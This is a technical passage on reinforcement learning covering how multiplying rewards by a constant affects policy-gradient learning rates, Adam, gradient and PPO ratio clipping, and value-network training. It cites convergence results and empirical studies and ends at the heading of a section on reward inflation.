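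## Policy-gradient step sizes and optimizers

Policy-gradient learners change the parameters of their policy in the direction that raises the expected return.

### From rewards to updates

In a single state, the expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$. Since $\nabla \pi(a) = \pi(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a)$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a)\big].$$

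The learner can estimate this average without knowing the rewards of the other actions. It samples an action, observes the reward and moves the parameters by $\eta\, r(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a)$. In longer tasks, the Q-value replaces the reward, and the average also runs over the states that the policy visits.

Most learners first subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from the reward. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

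$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \ln \pi(a)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

A common baseline is the value of the state, which turns the reward into an advantage. If someone adds 100 to both payoffs in the choice between A and B, the value rises by 100 as well and every update stays the same. If someone multiplies the payoffs by $c$, the advantage grows by the factor $c$ and the update becomes

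$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,c\,A(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a).$$

The learning rate and the multiplier appear only as the product $\eta c$. With the same random draws, rewards ten times larger and a learning rate ten times smaller give the same policies from the first update to the last. (A baseline fixed by hand would also have to be ten times larger.)

In the running example, let one parameter $\theta$, called a logit, set the probability of A to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of $J = pc$ is then $c\,p(1-p)$. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with $\eta = 1$, one step moves $\theta$ to $c/4$. This raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.56 when $c = 1$, and to 0.92 when $c = 10$. Ten steps with $c = 1$ raise it only to 0.87, because the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.12 as $p$ increases.

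Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a convergence bound for exact-gradient updates to a softmax policy with one logit per action and rewards between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 2/5 and a uniform start over $K$ actions, the expected reward is within $5K^2/t$ of the best after $t$ steps. This learning rate is safe because the gradient of $J$ changes at a rate of at most 5/2. Rewards $c$ times larger raise that limit to $5c/2$, so the corresponding safe learning rate is $2/(5c)$.

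### How a long step locks in a poor action

With exact gradients and two actions, every step favors the better action, so a large step does no harm. A step based on sampled rewards can favor the worse action. Suppose A now gives a reward of $+c$ with probability 55% and $-c$ otherwise, B always gives 0, and the learner uses no baseline. If the learner starts at 50/50 and receives $-c$ the first time it tries A, $\theta$ falls by $\eta c/2$. With $\eta c = 1$, the probability of A drops to 0.38. With $\eta c = 10$, it drops to 0.007, so the learner tries A again about once in 150 steps, and choosing B leaves $\theta$ unchanged because the reward is 0.

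The exact gradient would not help much at that point. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions give rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy picks the best one with small probability $2\epsilon$. The policy's expected reward is almost 1 below the maximum, yet the gradient's length is at most $3\epsilon$.

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, measured how often learners get stuck. One action paid $+1$ or $-1$ with an average of 0.1, and the other paid $+1$ or $-1$ with an average of 0. The table gives the share of 10,000 runs that had earned less than a coin flip would have:

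| Learning rate | After 5,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% |

They also proved that, for two actions, the learning rate $\eta$ has a threshold close to the gap $\Delta$ between the average rewards, which is 0.1 here. Below the threshold, the total reward lost to wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $T$. Above it, there are tasks on which the loss grows roughly like $T^{1-\Delta/\eta}$, which is $\sqrt{T}$ when $\eta = 2\Delta$. Runs that don't get stuck have a loss proportional to $1/\eta$, so they do better at higher learning rates, and a designer who looks only at typical runs will tend to choose a rate that is too high.

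Scaling up the rewards lowers the limit on the learning rate. The theorem's limit, $\eta < \Delta$, assumes rewards between $-1$ and 1, so it can't be applied directly to rewards outside that range. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10, so if the gap $\Delta$ starts at 0.1, the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.01 even though the gap grows to 1. The limit behaves like the gap divided by the variance of the rewards. Multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies the gap by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$, so it multiplies the limit by $1/c$.

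Steps need to be smaller when there are more actions. Baudry and colleagues conjecture a learning-rate threshold near $2\Delta/K$ for $K$ actions. Using a continuous-time approximation of the learner, Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, found a harder case, in which two actions are nearly equally good and many others are much worse. The two good actions soon gain probability from the bad ones, but whichever does better by chance early on gains it faster. Unless the learning rate is of order $\Delta^2$ or less, the policy has nearly settled on one of the two at random by the time the bad actions have lost their probability. If it settled on the worse of the two, it then rarely tries the better one and has little chance to correct the mistake.

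A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), gives a rate that is safe for ordinary discrete steps and rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max} \ln(nK)},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps to the best action and $n$ is the number of steps. With gaps of 0.1 and 1, ten actions and 10,000 steps, this comes to 0.000007. The constant 120 is probably loose, but the dependence on $\Delta_{\min}^2$ is not, unless discrete steps behave better than the continuous approximation. Rewards $c$ times larger again require dividing the rate by $c$.

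*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, given unlimited time, a softmax learner in a one-state task finds the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. Since the updates depend only on the product $\eta c$, the result also holds for any constant multiplier $c$. It holds because the update for a sampled action $a$ contains the factor $1-\pi(a)$, which shrinks the updates as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1. Even if the learner kept drawing the same action, the combined probability of the others would therefore fall no faster than $1/t$. These probabilities add up to infinity over time, so the learner is certain to try another action eventually. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute their logits as weighted sums of features,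 under conditions on those features.

Convergence can take a very long time, however. *Small steps no more* also reports an experiment with four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one of the ten runs with a rate of 100 was still stuck, as were three of the ten with a rate of 1,000. Keeping the rate at 1 and multiplying the rewards by 1,000 would have produced the same three failures.

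Limits on the step size are tighter in tasks with many steps, because returns are larger than individual rewards. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reviews a convergence guarantee that requires $\eta \le (1-\gamma)^3/8$, or about $10^{-7}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Under this limit, the time needed to get reasonably close to the best policy can grow exponentially with the size of the task, even with exact gradients.

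### Natural and normalized gradients

The natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much the policy changes, rather than how much the parameters change. For a softmax policy with one logit per action, a step with known rewards multiplies each probability $\pi(a)$ by $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. Raising the reward multiplier therefore still has the same effect as raising the learning rate $\eta$ by the same factor. When action A has reward $c$ and the other action has reward 0, the log-odds of A rise by $\eta c$ on every step, without the factor $p(1-p)$ that slows the plain gradient. Starting from 50/50 with $\eta = 1$, one step raises the probability of A to 0.73 when $c = 1$ and to 0.99995 when $c = 10$.

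This makes the natural gradient much faster than the plain one when rewards are known, but it is dangerous when actions are sampled. The learner then has to divide each sampled reward by the action's probability to get the right average, so picking a rare action can produce a huge update. Mei and colleagues proved that, with positive rewards and no baseline, a natural-gradient learner has a nonzero probability of converging to any given action, including the worst.

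The baseline then matters a great deal, although it doesn't change the average update. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used natural gradients on a task with two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and fixed the baseline at $-1$. Subtracting $-1$ turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so the learner raises the probability of whichever action it has just tried, including B. They ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the share that ended on B rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Multiplying the rewards and the baseline by $c$ would have the same effect as multiplying the step size by $c$. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 avoids the problem in this task, because trying A then raises A's probability and trying B lowers B's.

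The baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates can lead to a poor action. Chung and colleagues constructed a three-action task in which this happens, while another baseline with higher variance always leads to the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's value as the baseline is enough for natural gradients to converge to the best policy when rewards have no noise.

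A learner can cancel $c$ by dividing the gradient by its length, since both grow by the same factor. If it does this after every sample, it also loses the differences in reward size that it needs to compare actions. The normalized update for one sampled action depends only on the sign of the reward, so a reward of 0.01 raises that action's probability as much as a reward of 1 would. Mei and colleagues proved that this learner, too, can converge to any action. Averaging the gradient over many samples before dividing preserves more information about which actions earned larger rewards.

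Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) combines the two ideas. It looks for the step $x$ that improves the objective most while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy below a limit $d$. If $g$ is the gradient and the matrix $F$ describes how fast the divergence grows in each direction, the step is approximately

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

Multiplying $g$ by $c$ multiplies both $F^{-1}g$ and the square root in the denominator by $c$, so $x$ doesn't change. In the running example with $d = 0.01$, one step raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.57 whatever the value of $c$.

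### Adam

Most neural-network learners use the optimizer Adam, which adjusts the step separately for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) If all gradients are $c$ times larger, $m$ becomes $cm$ and $\sqrt{v}$ becomes $c\sqrt{v}$, so the step is

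$$\eta\,\frac{cm}{c\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/c}.$$

Multiplying the rewards by $c$ is therefore the same as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c$. This makes almost no difference when the gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$. In the running example, Adam's first step has length $\eta$ whether the reward for A is 1 or 1,000.

Adam's constant $\epsilon$ can matter in large networks, where the gradient for any one parameter may be tiny. If $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a parameter has a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, Adam moves it by 9% of the learning rate per step. With rewards 100 times larger, Adam moves it by 91% of the learning rate.

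Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, point out that Adam cancels the reward scale for the policy network but not for a value network, whose targets change with the reward multiplier $c$. They rescaled the value network's estimates before using them to train the policy network, so the policy updates kept their usual size. On some tasks, the multiplier still determined whether the agent learned well or not at all, which suggests that the value estimates were responsible. They write Adam with $\epsilon$ inside the square root, as $\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ is the same as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c^2$.

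The cancellation also needs the gradients to have been $c$ times larger from the start. If the scale changes during training, $v$ takes time to catch up. With the usual settings, each update replaces a tenth of $m$ but only a thousandth of $v$. The table shows what happens to a parameter whose gradient is steady until it suddenly becomes 100 times larger or smaller:

| Updates after the change | Step if the gradient grew | Step if the gradient shrank |
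|---|---|---|
| 12 | $6.6\,\eta$ | $0.29\,\eta$ |
| 100 | $3.2\,\eta$ | $0.01\,\eta$ |
| 1,000 | $1.3\,\eta$ | $0.02\,\eta$ |

After a jump in reward size, the steps are several times too long for a while, and after a drop, the parameter hardly moves for thousands of updates. An agent that finds its first large reward late in training can cause such a jump even if $c$ stays fixed. Giving the averages $m$ and $v$ the same decay rate prevents the overly long steps, because $m^2$ can then never exceed $v$ and no step is longer than $\eta$.

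Finally, Adam rescales the total gradient without changing the relative weight of its parts. If rewards are multiplied by $c$ and the objective is expected reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy, the gradient is $c\,g_r + \alpha\,g_H$, where $g_r$ and $g_H$ are the gradients of the expected original reward and the entropy. Adam can cancel a factor that multiplies both terms but not a change in $c/\alpha$, so the soft-optimal policy depends on the reward scale as much as it would without Adam.

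### Clipping gradients and clipping ratios

Many learners also limit the length of the gradient. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they shrink it to length $\tau$ and keep its direction. The reward multiplier $c$ then affects the size of the update only while the gradient is shorter than $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$ in the running example, the learner leaves the slope of 0.25 at $c = 1$ unchanged. At $c = 10$ it cuts the slope from 2.5 to 0.5, so the probability of A goes to 0.62 instead of 0.92, and any larger $c$ also gives 0.62. The threshold must be multiplied by $c$ to clip the same updates as before.

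PPO limits the change in the policy instead. Each round of training starts from a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that has just collected data. For each sampled action with estimated advantage $A$, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)},$$

where clip forces $\rho$ into the given range and $\delta$ is often 0.2. Once the probability of a good action has risen by 20%, raising it further no longer improves the objective. The range contains no rewards, and multiplying every advantage by $c$ multiplies the whole objective by $c$. The point at which clipping begins is therefore the same for every $c$.

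With plain gradient steps, the size of the rewards still affects how far the policy moves before clipping takes effect. At the start of a round $\rho$ is 1, so clipping doesn't limit the first step. In the running example, small steps bring the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.6, where the gradient becomes zero for the rest of the round. With $c = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, the first plain gradient step raises the probability to 0.92, a ratio of 1.85. The gradient is also zero there, so clipping doesn't bring the policy back. The step length therefore has to be controlled some other way, usually with Adam, often along with dividing the advantages by their standard deviation.

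### Step size and the sharpness of the policy

A learning rate that suits the rewards at the start of training can become too high as the policy becomes less random. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed this for PPO with continuous actions. A neural network outputs an average action $\mu$, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$.

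For a single action, the derivative of $\ln \pi(a)$ with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Since $a$ typically lies about $\sigma$ away from $\mu$, the gradient has size about $1/\sigma$. The second derivatives have terms of size $1/\sigma^2$, which set the objective's sharpness, meaning its largest curvature in any direction. Under some conditions on averages, the paper proves lower bounds on the gradient and sharpness of PPO's clipped objective that grow at these rates as $\sigma$ shrinks.

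Plain gradient steps become unstable when $\eta$ exceeds about 2 divided by the sharpness. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, that limit falls by a factor of 100. The advantage multiplies every term of the curvature, so rewards ten times larger lower the limit by another factor of ten. Adam cancels the effect of larger rewards on the limit but not the effect of smaller $\sigma$. Even under Adam, a larger $c$ at a fixed $\alpha$ can indirectly make the learning rate too high, because it weakens the entropy bonus that keeps $\sigma$ from shrinking.

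Grieco and colleagues checked the growth rates on a simulated robot arm by resetting $\sigma$ to its initial value every 500 iterations. Over 30 runs, the size of the gradient grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$, and the sharpness grew about as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. They also tested a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. Researchers use this task to study loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. With ordinary PPO, both $\sigma$ and the reward collapsed. Multiplying the learning rate by $\sigma^2$ prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the best methods.

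The factor $\sigma^2$ may reduce Adam's steps more than necessary. Adam's steps don't grow with the gradient, and the change in the policy is proportional to the shift in $\mu$ divided by $\sigma$, so a learning rate proportional to $\sigma$ would keep that change about constant. A policy with a small $\sigma$ also explores little, and changing the learning rate can't fix that. When the researchers forced ordinary PPO to follow the values of $\sigma$ recorded under one of the better methods, it did about as well as that method. After they locked one joint of the robot arm, a single reset of $\sigma$ helped the agent adapt much faster than any entropy bonus they tried.

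### A value loss in the same network

Some learners use one network for both the policy and the value estimate. Shared layers compute features $f$, and a final layer with weights $u$, the value head, turns them into an estimate $V = u \cdot f$. The learner minimizes

$$-J + w\,(V - G)^2,$$

where $G$ is the observed return and $w$ is the weight of the value loss.

When rewards are $c$ times larger, the policy loss's gradient grows by a factor of $c$, but the value loss's gradient in the shared layers grows by $c^2$. The gradient of the value loss $w(V-G)^2$ with respect to the shared features is $2w(V-G)u$, where $V$ is the value estimate, $G$ is the return and $u$ is the value head's weight vector. At the same stage of learning, the estimates must be $c$ times larger, so $u$ and the error $V-G$ are too. With $c = 100$, the value loss has 100 times as much influence on the shared layers,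 relative to the policy loss, as before. Dividing $w$ by $c$ restores the balance.

Clipping the joint gradient to a maximum length makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the policy and value parts are at right angles, each has length 1 at $c = 1$, and the maximum is 0.5. Clipping then shortens the policy part to 0.35. At $c = 100$ the parts have lengths 100 and 10,000, and clipping shortens the policy part to 0.005. Adam can restore the lost length for parameters that only the policy uses, but not for those it shares with the value function.

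Dividing $w$ by $c$ is exact only if the value head's weights also start $c$ times larger and its learning rate is $c\eta$. The head needs the higher learning rate because its own gradient, $2w(V-G)f$, stays the same when the loss weight is $w/c$, but its weights have to move $c$ times as far. Without these two changes, the right loss weight depends on the stage of training. While the head still has its usual small starting weights, the value gradient in the shared layers grows only by a factor of about $c$, like the policy's, so the loss weight can stay at $w$. As the head's weights grow toward $cu$, the right loss weight moves toward $w/c$.

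### What to change when rewards are multiplied by c

The table collects the changes that keep the sequence of policies the same:

| Setting | Change | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature $\alpha$ and KL coefficient $\beta$ | × $c$ | If the reward part of the gradient grows by $c$ |
| Learning rate for plain or natural gradients | ÷ $c$ | If every other term in the objective also grows by $c$ |
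| A baseline fixed by hand | × $c$ | Always |
| Learning rate for Adam | None | If $\epsilon$ changes as below |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ | × $c$, or × $c^2$ inside the root | If the rewards have the new scale from the first update |
| Limit on gradient length | × $c$ | If the whole gradient grows by $c$ |
| PPO's ratio range, TRPO's KL limit | None | Always, though other settings may need to change |
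| Weight $w$ of a squared value loss in a shared network | ÷ $c$ | Only with the changes to the value head |

The first two rows work together. With an entropy bonus, the compensated plain update is

$$\frac{\eta}{c}\,\big(c\,g_r + c\alpha\,g_H\big) = \eta\,\big(g_r + \alpha\,g_H\big),$$

which is the original one. Dividing the learning rate by $c$ and leaving $\alpha$ alone would shrink the entropy part of the step and change the policy that the learner approaches. Penalties on the size of the parameters follow the same rule as $\alpha$ if they are part of the objective. If Adam applies weight decay as a separate step, it needs no change.

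The first row doesn't apply to a learner that divides its advantages by their standard deviation. This division removes the multiplier $c$ from the policy's gradient, so an entropy bonus outside the advantages should keep its old coefficient. But $\beta$ still has to be multiplied by $c$ if the learner subtracts the KL penalty from the rewards before computing advantages.

If the rewards are multiplied by $c$ in the middle of a run, Adam's stored averages must be rescaled too, $m$ by $c$ and $v$ by $c^2$. All of these compensations also assume that the advantages are $c$ times larger, which requires value estimates that have grown by the same factor. A separate value network removes the conflict over shared layers, but it still has to fit targets that are $c$ times as large.

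## Value estimation with tables, linear functions and neural networks

When rewards become $c$ times larger, the correct value estimates do too. Some learners still make exactly the same choices at every step while learning the larger values, and others don't, depending mostly on how they store their estimates.

### Tables and linear functions

Q-learning with a table extends the earlier scale-invariant program, which kept one estimate per action, to tasks with many states. It keeps one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. In the standard form, which *Reward Machines* (2020) sets out, the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$, arrives in $s'$ and computes the temporal-difference (TD) error

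$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

It then adds $\eta\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$. If $s'$ is terminal, the middle term is zero. As before, it picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally picks at random.

To see that $c$ makes no difference, run two copies of this learner with the same random draws, and give the second copy rewards $c$ times larger. Both tables start at zero, so at first the second table is $c$ times the first. Suppose this still holds at some later step. Both copies then rank the actions in the same order, pick the same action and arrive in the same state. The second copy's error is

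$$c\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} c\,Q(s',a') - c\,Q(s,a) = c\,\delta,$$

so after the update its table is again $c$ times the first. By induction, the two copies make the same choices forever.

Multiplying rewards by $c$ requires no change to the learning rate here. The value estimates should end up $c$ times further from zero, but each step is also $c$ times longer, so they get there in the same number of updates. A plain policy-gradient learner has to divide its learning rate by $c$, because its policy parameters should end up in the same place whatever the value of $c$.

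The proof also applies to linear functions, which compute each estimate as a weighted sum of features, $Q = w \cdot x$. The update adds $\eta\,\delta\,x$ to the weights. If the rewards and weights are $c$ times larger, so are the estimates, the error and the next change to the weights. A table is the special case in which each feature vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and *Reward Centering* (2024) uses one general update for both. Linear Q-learning can diverge, but the proof still holds in that case, and both copies diverge together.

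Three common changes break the invariance:

- **Nonzero starting values.** Suppose A pays $c$, B pays 0, both estimates start at 1, $\eta = 0.1$, and the learner always picks the higher estimate. At $c = 1$ it tries B at most once, since one try lowers B's estimate to 0.9 while A's stays at 1. At $c = 0.1$ both estimates fall with every try, and the learner tries B 22 times before settling on A. Multiplying the starting values by $c$ restores the original choices. Designers who start estimates high to encourage exploration therefore need to know the reward scale, unless they divide every reward by the size of the first nonzero one, as *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) proposes.
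- **Softmax action choice.** As with an entropy bonus, the temperature has to grow by the factor $c$.
- **Clipped errors.** Suppose A pays $c$, B pays $c/2$, both estimates start at zero, and the learner happens to try B first. With 10% random choices it then tries A on about 5% of steps. At $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, A's estimate overtakes B's after 7 tries, or about 140 steps. If the learner limits errors to the range from $-1$ to 1, then at $c = 100$ each try raises A's estimate by only 0.1, so it needs about 500 tries and 10,000 steps. The limit has to grow by the factor $c$ too.

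### Starting outputs and the distance to the target

A neural network computes its estimates from features that it learns. The proof fails here because the features $x$ now depend on earlier errors, and larger errors change them differently.

The network also starts with random weights, so its estimates are nonzero before it receives any reward. If the estimates differ by about 0.1 between actions, the differences hardly matter when the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. At $c = 0.01$, these random differences are ten times the true gap, and the learner's early updates go toward removing them.

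Setting the starting output to zero fixes only this problem. The weights still have to travel further to reach larger targets. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, worked out when a network stays close to its linearization, the linear function that matches its output and slopes at the starting weights. With a squared-error loss, it stays close if

$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2}$$

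is much smaller than 1. Here $f_0$ is the starting output, $y$ is the target, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If $f_0$ is zero, multiplying the targets by $c$ multiplies $\kappa$ by $c$.

Their theorems multiply the network's output by a factor $\alpha$ instead of changing the targets, but for squared error the two are equivalent:

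$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac12\|\alpha f - y\|^2 = \frac12\Big\|f - \frac{y}{\alpha}\Big\|^2.$$

On this reading, the theorems show that over a fixed training time and for small $c$, the weights move a distance proportional to $c$, and their path differs from that of the linearized network by at most a multiple of $c^2$. A network whose output starts at zero and whose targets are small enough therefore learns almost linearly, and shrinking the rewards further barely changes its choices. The theorems assume very small steps and fixed targets, but the targets in Q-learning change during training, so the result is only a guide there.

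In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, image classifiers trained in the near-linear regime did no better than some classical linear methods. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports a comparison in which the error fell with the number of examples $p$ roughly as $p^{-1/3}$ for near-linear networks and as $p^{-1/2}$ for networks that learned features. At these rates, halving the error takes about eight times as much data for near-linear networks and four times as much for the others. A very small reward multiplier may therefore make a network less accurate than it could be.

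### How fast the gradient grows

Larger rewards also increase the gradient of the value loss, which in a deep network grows faster than the rewards. Suppose a network has $L$ layers of weights, no bias terms, and hidden units called ReLUs, which output $\max(x, 0)$. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if each layer $i$'s weights are multiplied by a positive factor $k_i$, the network's output is multiplied by the product of all the factors. When the rewards are multiplied by $c$, this product must equal $c$ for the estimates to match the new rewards.

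The slope of the output with respect to layer $i$'s weights depends on all the other layers but not on the size of layer $i$ itself. It therefore grows by $c/k_i$. The TD error grows by $c$, and the gradient of the squared error is the product of the two, so it grows by

$$\frac{c^2}{k_i}.$$

If all layers share the growth equally, each layer's factor is $c^{1/L}$ and the gradient grows by a factor of $c^{2-1/L}$. Wu and colleagues derived the same exponent in their paper on ANS. They also covered bias terms, whose gradients in layer $i$ grow by a factor of $c^{2-i/L}$.

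| Layers of weights | Exponent | Growth at $c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear function) | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2,154 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3,981 |

In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) state a simpler law, in which the gradient grows as $c^2$. They reason that the TD error and the slope of $Q$ with respect to the weights both grow with $c$. The claim about the slope is right for a finished network whose output is multiplied by $c$, but in training the weights have to change to produce the larger output, and the slope depends on the weights. The problem is clearest in a table, where the slope of an entry with respect to itself is 1 at any reward size, so the gradient grows only as $c$.

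The square law can't hold in every layer of the network above, because every $k_i$ would have to be 1, but their product is $c$. If only the last layer grows, the law holds in all the earlier layers, and the last layer's gradient grows by a factor of $c$. For deep networks, the law is a reasonable approximation that somewhat overestimates the gradient's growth. With five layers and rewards 7.2 times larger, it predicts a 52-fold increase, compared with 35-fold if all five layers grow equally.

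The same calculation gives exact compensations for plain gradient steps on a squared error, as long as the way the learner picks actions doesn't depend on $c$:

| Value learner | Starting parameters | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Table or linear function | × $c$, so zero stays zero | Unchanged |
| Network with a linear last layer | Last layer × $c$, others unchanged | Last layer unchanged, others ÷ $c^2$ |
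| Bias-free ReLU network | All weights × $c^{1/L}$ | ÷ $c^{2-2/L}$ |

The second row works with bias terms and with any kind of hidden unit. The hidden layers follow the same path as before, and only the last layer's parameters are $c$ times larger.

### Dead units and large targets

Some networks use hidden units with bounded output, such as tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. At an input of 3, a tanh unit's slope is only 1% of its maximum. Large targets can push units into these flat regions, where they learn very slowly. ReLUs have no upper limit, but their output and slope are both zero for negative inputs. A unit whose input is negative on all the data is called "dead". Its own weights stop changing, and it recovers only if its inputs change.

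Wu and colleagues found that smaller rewards produced more dead units, which output zero on every sample in a batch, even though larger rewards produce larger gradients. They trained simulated robots with A2C and DDPG, two algorithms that pair a policy network with a value network. On a walking task, A2C produced more dead units with a reward multiplier of 0.5 than with larger multipliers, and the agent trained with the 0.5 multiplier never learned to walk well. Higher learning rates also produced more dead units, so raising the learning rate and raising the rewards have opposite effects on the number of dead units. Wu and colleagues point out that a new learning rate changes the length of each step but not its direction, while a new reward scale can reverse the sign of an error. For example, an estimate that starts at 0.5 has to fall to reach a target of 0.3 but rise to reach a target of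 3.

Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020) explain in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* how small targets kill a single ReLU. The unit's output is $\max(w \cdot x + b, 0)$. With normally distributed inputs, the share of inputs that activate it depends only on the ratio of $b$ to the length of $w$, and at a ratio of −4 it is about 0.003%. When targets are small, the best parameters are close to zero, where the parameter regions for live and dead units meet. An optimizer with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, tends to overshoot by an amount that depends on how far away the parameters started. This distance doesn't shrink with the targets. At a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters begin to oscillate when momentum exceeds about 0.7, and Adam normally uses 0.9. Without momentum, most starting points led to the right answer even with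 targets a thousand times smaller.

For a single ReLU, multiplying the starting weights and bias by $c$ removes the effect completely. Arnekvist and colleagues proved that no single factor can do this for networks with hidden layers and biases, which is why the table above uses different factors for different layers. They note that in reinforcement learning nobody knows the right factor in advance.

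Dead units can't explain all of the sensitivity to reward scale. Leaky ReLUs can't die in this way because they let a small signal through for negative inputs, yet Wu and colleagues found that their results with leaky ReLUs still depended strongly on the reward multiplier. A network can also have more units than it needs. On a hopping task, the two higher learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0007, led to more dead units than 0.0001 and 0.00001 but also to higher returns.

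Large targets also damage a network's ability to learn. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found that the larger the average target a network had first learned to fit, the worse it did when trained on a new task. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes a similar test in which a network predicted a number between −1 and 1 from an image, plus a constant $b$. Although raising $b$ shouldn't make the problem harder, a network trained with squared error lost its ability to fit the targets quickly as $b$ increased. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that networks tend to store such a constant in their weights instead of their bias terms, and that the large squared errors may make the weights grow rapidly. These tests changed an offset, but scaling up rewards also raises the average target if most rewards are positive.

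Smaller rewards can therefore help. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a Q-network to adjust a search algorithm on problems of different sizes. The rewards grew with problem size, and dividing them by that size greatly improved the results. However, the best policies came early in training, and performance later became erratic.

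### Two early studies of DDPG

DDPG was one of the first algorithms for which researchers routinely tuned the reward multiplier. Its value network estimates Q-values for continuous actions, and its policy network learns to output the action with the highest estimate. Several early papers multiplied all rewards by 0.1 to keep DDPG stable.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested a range of reward multipliers on two simulated robots, with five runs each. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, learning failed at multipliers below 0.01. Multipliers of 1 and 10 often did well, but the pattern varied between the robots and changed with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a fixed average and spread. One possible reason is that larger weights feeding into a normalized layer no longer make its output larger, so the last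 layer's weights have to grow more. The default settings also penalized large weights in the value network. When rewards are small enough, this penalty can outweigh the benefit of fitting them, which may have contributed to the failures.

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), which shares some authors with the previous study, concluded that rescaling rewards does not improve DDPG. On HalfCheetah, unscaled rewards led to much higher returns than rewards multiplied by the recommended 0.1. A multiplier of 1 did well in both studies, although their conclusions sound contradictory. The results conflict more clearly with the earlier papers that had favored 0.1.

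The studies used different code and networks, and DDPG's results vary a lot between runs. Henderson and colleagues reported an experiment in which DDPG's average return on HalfCheetah was 5,037, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. Islam and colleagues split ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five and got visibly different learning curves. Five runs are enough to detect a complete failure to learn, but not to reliably distinguish between multipliers that work about equally well.

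### Reward inflation

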